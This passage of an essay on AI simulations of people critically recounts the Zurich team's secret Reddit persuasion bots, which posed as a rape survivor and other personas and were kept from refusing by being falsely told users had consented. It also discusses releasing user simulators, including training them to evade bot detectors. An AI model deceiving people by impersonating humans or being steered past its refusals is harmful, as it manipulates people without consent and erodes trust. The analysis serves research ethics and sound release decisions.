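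If researchers always follow a simulation with studies of people, much of the disagreement disappears, because the simulation only helps them decide what to ask. The hard cases are those where a study of people would be unethical. Even Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept that replacing human participants with simulations may be justified when taking part could harm people.

Li and colleagues quote a team that says simulated people "can serve as crash dummies" for security and privacy experiments. Crash dummies are informative because engineers have compared them with what collisions do to human bodies. Simulated people are harder to check against real people when the experiment they replace would be more harmful. For example, researchers cannot ethically expose suicidal teenagers to a manipulative chatbot to see whether simulated teenagers respond the same way.

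Researchers can sometimes compare a simulation with harm that has already happened, as Slingshot AI's team did when it checked simulated sessions against its chatbot's real failures. They can also use old experiments. According to Stanford's business school, Sadegh Shirani and Mohsen Bayati showed 20,000 simulated users messages based on those in a Facebook experiment during the 2010 election. But using old experiments requires that someone has already experimented on people.

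### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Research on real people can also go badly wrong. The Reddit forum r/changemyview invites people to post an opinion and hear arguments against it. On 26 April 2025, its moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly used AI bots there to study persuasion. The bots posted 1,783 comments over four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

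404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes what the bots wrote. One claimed to be a man who had survived statutory rape at 15 and gave details of the abuse. Another posed as a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. For some comments, a second language model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts so that the bot could tailor its argument.

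The researchers instructed the model not to worry about ethics or privacy and falsely told it that the users had given informed consent, presumably to keep it from refusing.

The bot that posed as a rape survivor deceived real people on the forum and presented invented testimony as a survivor's, even though invented personas seem the kind of simulation least likely to wrong anyone. The same persona would be harmless in a closed test of a counselling chatbot. According to a statement quoted in *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments*, the researchers wronged the people they may have manipulated, the groups they impersonated, the forum, and other scientists who depend on public trust.

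Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) gives the researchers' defence. They said they had read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful, and that telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They also reportedly said they had tailored comments using only broad characteristics, but The Decoder points out that in their registered plan they instructed the AI to use personal information to make its arguments more persuasive.

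Ho (2025) reports in the Washington Post that an ethics committee had already reviewed the project, which examined whether AI could reduce political polarisation and included four studies, one of them involving chatbots in online forums. The committee warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions weren't legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the researchers didn't follow the recommendations.

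According to a draft of the results quoted by iAfrica, the AI's comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's, judging by how often users marked their opinion as changed, and no user had raised concerns about AI. The comparison is weak evidence that AI argues better, because the bots could invent whatever life experience suited the argument. Some users may also have suspected AI without posting about it.

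Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots on the forum. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined the moderators' request to stop publication, saying the risks were minimal and the findings important.

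Reddit banned the bots' accounts and announced formal legal demands. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit*. Within days, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter ethics reviews. The forum's users therefore bore the burden of an experiment that was never scientifically reviewed or published.

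### Would a simulation have been enough?

The Zurich team could have answered some of its questions with simulated forum users. For example, it could have given the model thousands of invented posts and counted how often it claimed to be a rape survivor to win an argument. A simulation is a cheaper way to find out what a model will write than a live forum, and it doesn't deceive anyone.

Pohl and colleagues found that models are poor at predicting which Reddit comments will convince people, so a simulation couldn't have reliably shown how real people would respond. It also couldn't have shown whether the forum's members would notice the bots, unless someone had already established that simulated members get suspicious as often as real ones.

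The team had other options besides a simulation and a secret experiment. The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on users who hadn't consented. Velez et al. and Gressel et al. both studied covert influence on people who had signed up for a study. People can agree to take part in an experiment without knowing everything about it.

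Paid volunteers behave differently from people on a forum, so these methods lose some realism, which matters. Defenders of the Zurich team can also argue that propagandists won't ask for consent. Yet the team could have approached the moderators without warning individual users. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum gladly helps researchers, especially those who ask beforehand. The moderators might well have refused, but that isn't a good reason not to ask them.

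### Accepted and disputed limits

Most people on either side of these arguments could accept three limits:

- Researchers shouldn't present simulated people as real to anyone who hasn't agreed to take part in a study.
- Anyone who copies an identifiable living person should get that person's permission for the particular use and offer a way to withdraw it.
- Researchers should label simulated answers as simulated, and shouldn't rely on them alone for important decisions about a group.

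Developers of simulations already accept much of the third limit. In their 2026 revision, Park and colleagues write that their findings don't establish that simulations can or should replace observations of people.

There is less agreement about material that people have already shared. Some would allow any research on public posts and donated chats, while others would ask for new permission before anyone trained a simulator on them. People also disagree about secret experiments. The University of Zurich thought the Reddit findings were valuable enough to publish despite how the team got them, but the moderators thought publication would encourage more such experiments.

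Park and colleagues also raise the question of simulating the dead, who can't withdraw permission or correct a false quotation. They suggest that policymakers consider bright-line rules on when AI may simulate people. Such rules would be easiest to write for copies of named, living individuals, because a particular person can say no. It is much less clear who could give or refuse permission for a whole group.

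## Releasing user simulators responsibly

Even if everyone whose words went into a simulator had consented, its developers would still have to decide who else may use it. User simulators are dual use, meaning the same capability serves helpful and harmful ends. A simulator that imitates people more closely is generally more useful for both.

### One simulator, several uses

In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) built simulated shoe buyers whose patience a tester can set in advance. They ran 500 conversations with each of four AI shop assistants. Impatient buyers became frustrated in 38.6% of conversations with a dry, long-winded expert, but in only 9.8% with an assistant that acknowledged their feelings. A shop could use this result to frustrate its customers less, but a fraudster could run the same test to learn which manner keeps an impatient target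 talking.

Zhou and colleagues name four ways to misuse a simulator like their OdysSim. Someone could impersonate a real person or group, write tailored manipulative dialogue in bulk, pass off simulated participants as human, or tune a chatbot to hold people's attention even when this harms their welfare.

Simulators posing as participants would damage the evidence on persuasion, because many persuasion experiments pay strangers to take part online. One person could fill hundreds of places with simulators and collect the payments. If a tenth of the participants were simulators that never changed their answers, researchers would measure a true effect of ten points as nine. Simulators that all favored the same answers could do more damage, and researchers might not know which answers to remove.

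Simulators can also be used to train agents. *CustomerLM* is a simulated buyer that its developers trained on 8,284 sales dialogues and released for public use, including commercial use. Ordinary models playing a customer sometimes switch roles and start selling. GPT-4o did this in 17.4% of dialogues and CustomerLM in 8.8%. CustomerLM can also express scepticism and walk away. This makes it better for testing whether a sales agent drives customers away, but also for training an agent to stop them from leaving. The sales agent's developer determines how the simulator is used by choosing what to reward.

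### What developers warned of and what they released

Zhou and colleagues released OdysSim's models, training data and code. In their ethics statement, they describe the simulator as a tool for controlled research rather than a stand-in for people. They list safeguards including "research-oriented licensing", guidance on discouraged uses, and reminders to label the output as synthetic. They also removed conversations that contained personal details.

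Some of these safeguards are hard to find in the release. Two companies that host models for customers list the licence as MIT, in Featherless' *cmu-lti/osim-8b* (2026) and FriendliAI's *osim-4b-post*. The MIT licence has no research-only condition and lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. In early June 2026, the Carnegie Mellon team's download page for one version, CMU LTI's *osim-8b-mid*, listed intended uses but no discouraged ones, and had no reminder about labelling. The page for a smaller version, CMU LTI's *osim-4b*, had only a few lines of description. The team may have planned to add the guidance later, but people could already download the models.

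Microsoft released its user simulator, UserLM, for researchers who evaluate assistants. The *UserLM-8b model card* advises against commercial or real-world use without further testing. It warns that the simulator can drift out of its role or invent requirements, but doesn't mention impersonation or manipulation. Microsoft withheld the processed training data and the scripts that produced it, but noted that the UserLM paper describes them in enough detail for others to rebuild them.

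Zhu and colleagues, who built Slingshot AI's mental health simulator, warn that developers could use such simulators to train systems for engagement instead of wellbeing, or to manipulate vulnerable people. They published their code but withheld the transcripts, which they considered too sensitive to release. Zhang and colleagues, who audited simulated Reddit users, warn that others could use their methods to write persuasive messages or fake public opinion. They say they release nothing optimised for persuasion "beyond the auditing pipeline itself". This exception is large because the pipeline includes the method of adding favourable arguments, which shifted simulated opinions far more than rewording did.

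| Artefact | Risks the developers name | What they released | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OdysSim | Impersonation, tailored manipulation, fake participants, tuning for engagement | Models, data and code | Removal of personal details; promised guidance missing from the two download pages in early June |
| UserLM | Drifting out of role, invented details, bias | Model | Advice to use it for research; processed data withheld |
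| Slingshot AI's simulator | Tuning for engagement, manipulation of vulnerable people, bias | Code | Transcripts withheld |
| Audit of simulated Reddit users | Persuasive messages, fake public opinion | Auditing pipeline | No other components optimised for persuasion |

The safeguards often address a different risk from the one in the warning. Withholding the transcripts protects the people who confided in Slingshot AI's chatbot, but another company could still run the published code on its own customers' conversations and use the result to train a chatbot for engagement.

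### Reasons to publish

Outsiders can find faults that a simulator's developers missed. Naous and colleagues showed that UserLM exposed weaknesses in an assistant that a simulated user based on GPT-4o did not reveal. Because Microsoft released the model, other researchers could test it on customer service tasks, where it had trouble following complicated instructions. A company that relied only on the original results might have used it for such tasks.

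Open release also lets more people test chatbots. The largest AI companies can train simulators on huge numbers of private conversations, but universities and consumer groups can't. If realistic simulators were available only to those companies, outsiders would find it harder to check claims that a chatbot doesn't manipulate people.

Defenders of openness can add that much of the danger already exists. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* changed only the simulator's instructions, yet its simulated customers passed for human about as often as real people did. The sample was small, with 16 judges and 87 conversations.

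Good instructions took work to find, however. The researchers used an automated search that compared simulated customers with hundreds of real conversations. On retail tasks, a detector gave simulated customers with the ordinary instructions an average 11% chance of being human. The average was 29% for personas that a model wrote in one attempt, 78% for those from the search and 95% for real people. Someone who simply asks a chatbot to act human therefore gets a much weaker imitation. But once someone has found good instructions, others can easily copy them.

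### Reasons to hold back

People often recognise a bot by its assistant habits, and training on human messages removes many of them. Zhou and colleagues compared OdysSim after its first stage of training with a model trained on ordinary assistant data. The assistant-style model wrote replies about twice as long as people's, with frequent bullet points, headings and openings such as "I'd be happy to". OdysSim's replies matched people's in length, its use of formatting was within one percentage point of theirs, and it used the assistant-style openings less than half as often as the other model. On an automatic measure of how human text sounds, the finished OdysSim scored 11.9, compared with 7.0 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.2 for the ordinary assistant version of the small model it was built on.

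Zhu and colleagues went further by rewarding their simulator for fooling a detector. Before this training, team members shown a real and a simulated conversation picked the real one 67% of the time. After three rounds of training, they were right 55% of the time, which on 100 pairs could be chance. These judges already knew the simulators' quirks, so other people would probably do no better. Someone could also adapt the published method to evade a particular bot detector by using that detector to score the simulator's messages.

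In the same experiment, a detector trained on the latest version of the simulator after the second round was right about 67% of the time by the fifth turn and 76% by the tenth, compared with 56% for the human judges. Software can therefore help defenders by picking up patterns that people miss, especially in longer conversations. But training such a detector requires many examples from the simulator, which is a reason to give defenders access even if the public has none.

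The strongest objection to releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is that nobody can recall them. UserLM's download page shows 3,467 downloads in a month and links to 21 compressed versions. On 28 June 2026, a user called liminalstoat published *osim-4b-mlx-4bit*, a 2.1-gigabyte version of OdysSim that runs on a Mac or an iPhone. This version has legitimate uses, and its page showed only 36 downloads in a month, but Zhou and colleagues couldn't delete the copies if they changed their minds. Microsoft promises to update UserLM's page with fixes if people report problems, but this doesn't change files that people have already saved.

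### What a release adds

A harmful use doesn't count fully against a release if people could do the same thing without it. The relevant quantity is the difference:

added risk = harm possible with the release − harm possible with the best existing alternative

Suppose 45 of 100 fake participants get through a survey's checks when a fraudster uses a new simulator, and 40 do when the fraudster uses a general model with good instructions. Releasing the simulator adds only five, because the other 40 would have got through anyway. But if the new simulator also costs a tenth as much to run, the same budget buys ten times as many attempts, and 450 fakes get through instead of 40.

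OdysSim may help fraudsters more by being cheap to run than by being realistic. On the overall index of how closely simulated customers match real ones, it scored slightly below DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model that was already free to download. A well-funded fraudster would therefore gain little by that measure. But OdysSim is small enough to run privately on a good laptop, and it sounds much more human than the ordinary assistant version of the same small model.

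Withholding a simulator also achieves less if others can rebuild it cheaply. UserLM took 227 hours to train on four graphics cards, which would cost about $900 at a dollar per card per hour. Keeping the weights private would hardly have stopped a skilled team from building its own simulator, though it might have stopped people who could not train a model.

Developers could directly measure the risk a new simulator adds by comparing it with the best existing alternative. They could run their own survey, so that no real study is at risk, and test whether each simulator passes the survey's checks. They could also train two copies of a sales agent, one with each simulator as a practice partner, and compare how often the agents pressure consenting people and how often those people give in.

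*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reports a harmless version of the second test, in which two customer service agents' success rates with real people differed by seven percentage points. Researchers would need roughly 700 chats with each agent to detect a difference of that size reliably. A large company could afford that, but it would be a serious expense for a university team.

### What each safeguard stops

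**Limited access.** *Be.FM* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes its model of human behaviour as one of the first open ones of its kind, but its download page says access is limited to private sharing and asks people to apply through a form. A form deters casual and anonymous misuse and records who has the model. It also causes delays and tends to favour applicants from well-known institutions, and an approved user can still leak the file. Developers can prevent such leaks by keeping the weights and letting testers message the simulator online. They can then limit the number of messages and cut off anyone who misuses it. However, the developers have to pay for the computing, and testers have to show an outside organisation how their unreleased agents behave.

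A research-only licence gives developers grounds to act against a company that uses their simulator to train a pushy sales agent, though a scammer will ignore the licence. It can also exclude a small firm that only wants to check its own chatbot for manipulation. The MIT licence lets the small firm use the simulator, but gives developers no grounds to object when the other company trains its sales agent.

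Withholding a simulator's training conversations protects the people in them, whatever happens to the model. It also makes the simulator harder to reproduce if the data are scarce. Few organisations could replace Slingshot AI's 160,000 mental health sessions, whereas UserLM's source, WildChat, is public. But when the data are withheld, outsiders can't check whose conversations are missing or whether the simulator repeats private details.

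Documentation that clearly states whom a simulator represents prevents honest mistakes. Zhou and colleagues warn that their data overrepresent English-language internet text and Western cultures, and Microsoft says it designed and tested UserLM only in English. A company testing a chatbot for customers in Nigeria needs to know this. Documentation takes little effort, but it has to be where people download the model. The warning in the OdysSim paper was missing from the *osim-8b-mid* page.

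A watermark is a hidden but detectable statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. It works best when the developer runs the simulator, because someone who runs the model on their own computer can usually leave out the step that adds the pattern. Short texts also carry less of the pattern than long ones. Real customers often type only a few words at a time, so a realistic simulator's messages would often be too short to show a watermark individually, and detectors would have to combine many of them.

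**Misuse tests.** Stanford SNAP's *humanlm-opinion*, which anyone can download, simulates people's opinions. Its developers checked whether training it to imitate people had weakened the starting model's safety behaviour. FriendliAI's *HumanLM*, a copy of the documentation, gives the results on a scale from 0 to 7, where lower is safer. Scores improved for violence (4.40 to 4.20) and self-harm (3.90 to 3.60) but worsened for sexual content (4.30 to 4.45) and hate (3.35 to 3.55). Comparing the simulator with its starting model was the right approach because it shows what the new training changed. But the tests didn't cover manipulation or impersonation, the misuses that a realistic simulator makes easier. A developer could add simple tests for these, such as whether the simulator claims to be human when someone sincerely asks.

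The right combination depends on the simulator. Open release is easiest to defend for a general customer simulator, because similar tools already exist and many people could use it to find faults in chatbots. Its download page should still carry the warnings. Developers have a much stronger case for keeping the weights private when a simulator is trained on people in distress or accurately predicts which listeners will give in to pressure. Outsiders would struggle to rebuild such a model, and the people most at risk would be those least able to protect themselves. When developers are unsure, they should start with limited access, because they can widen access later but can't take back published weights.
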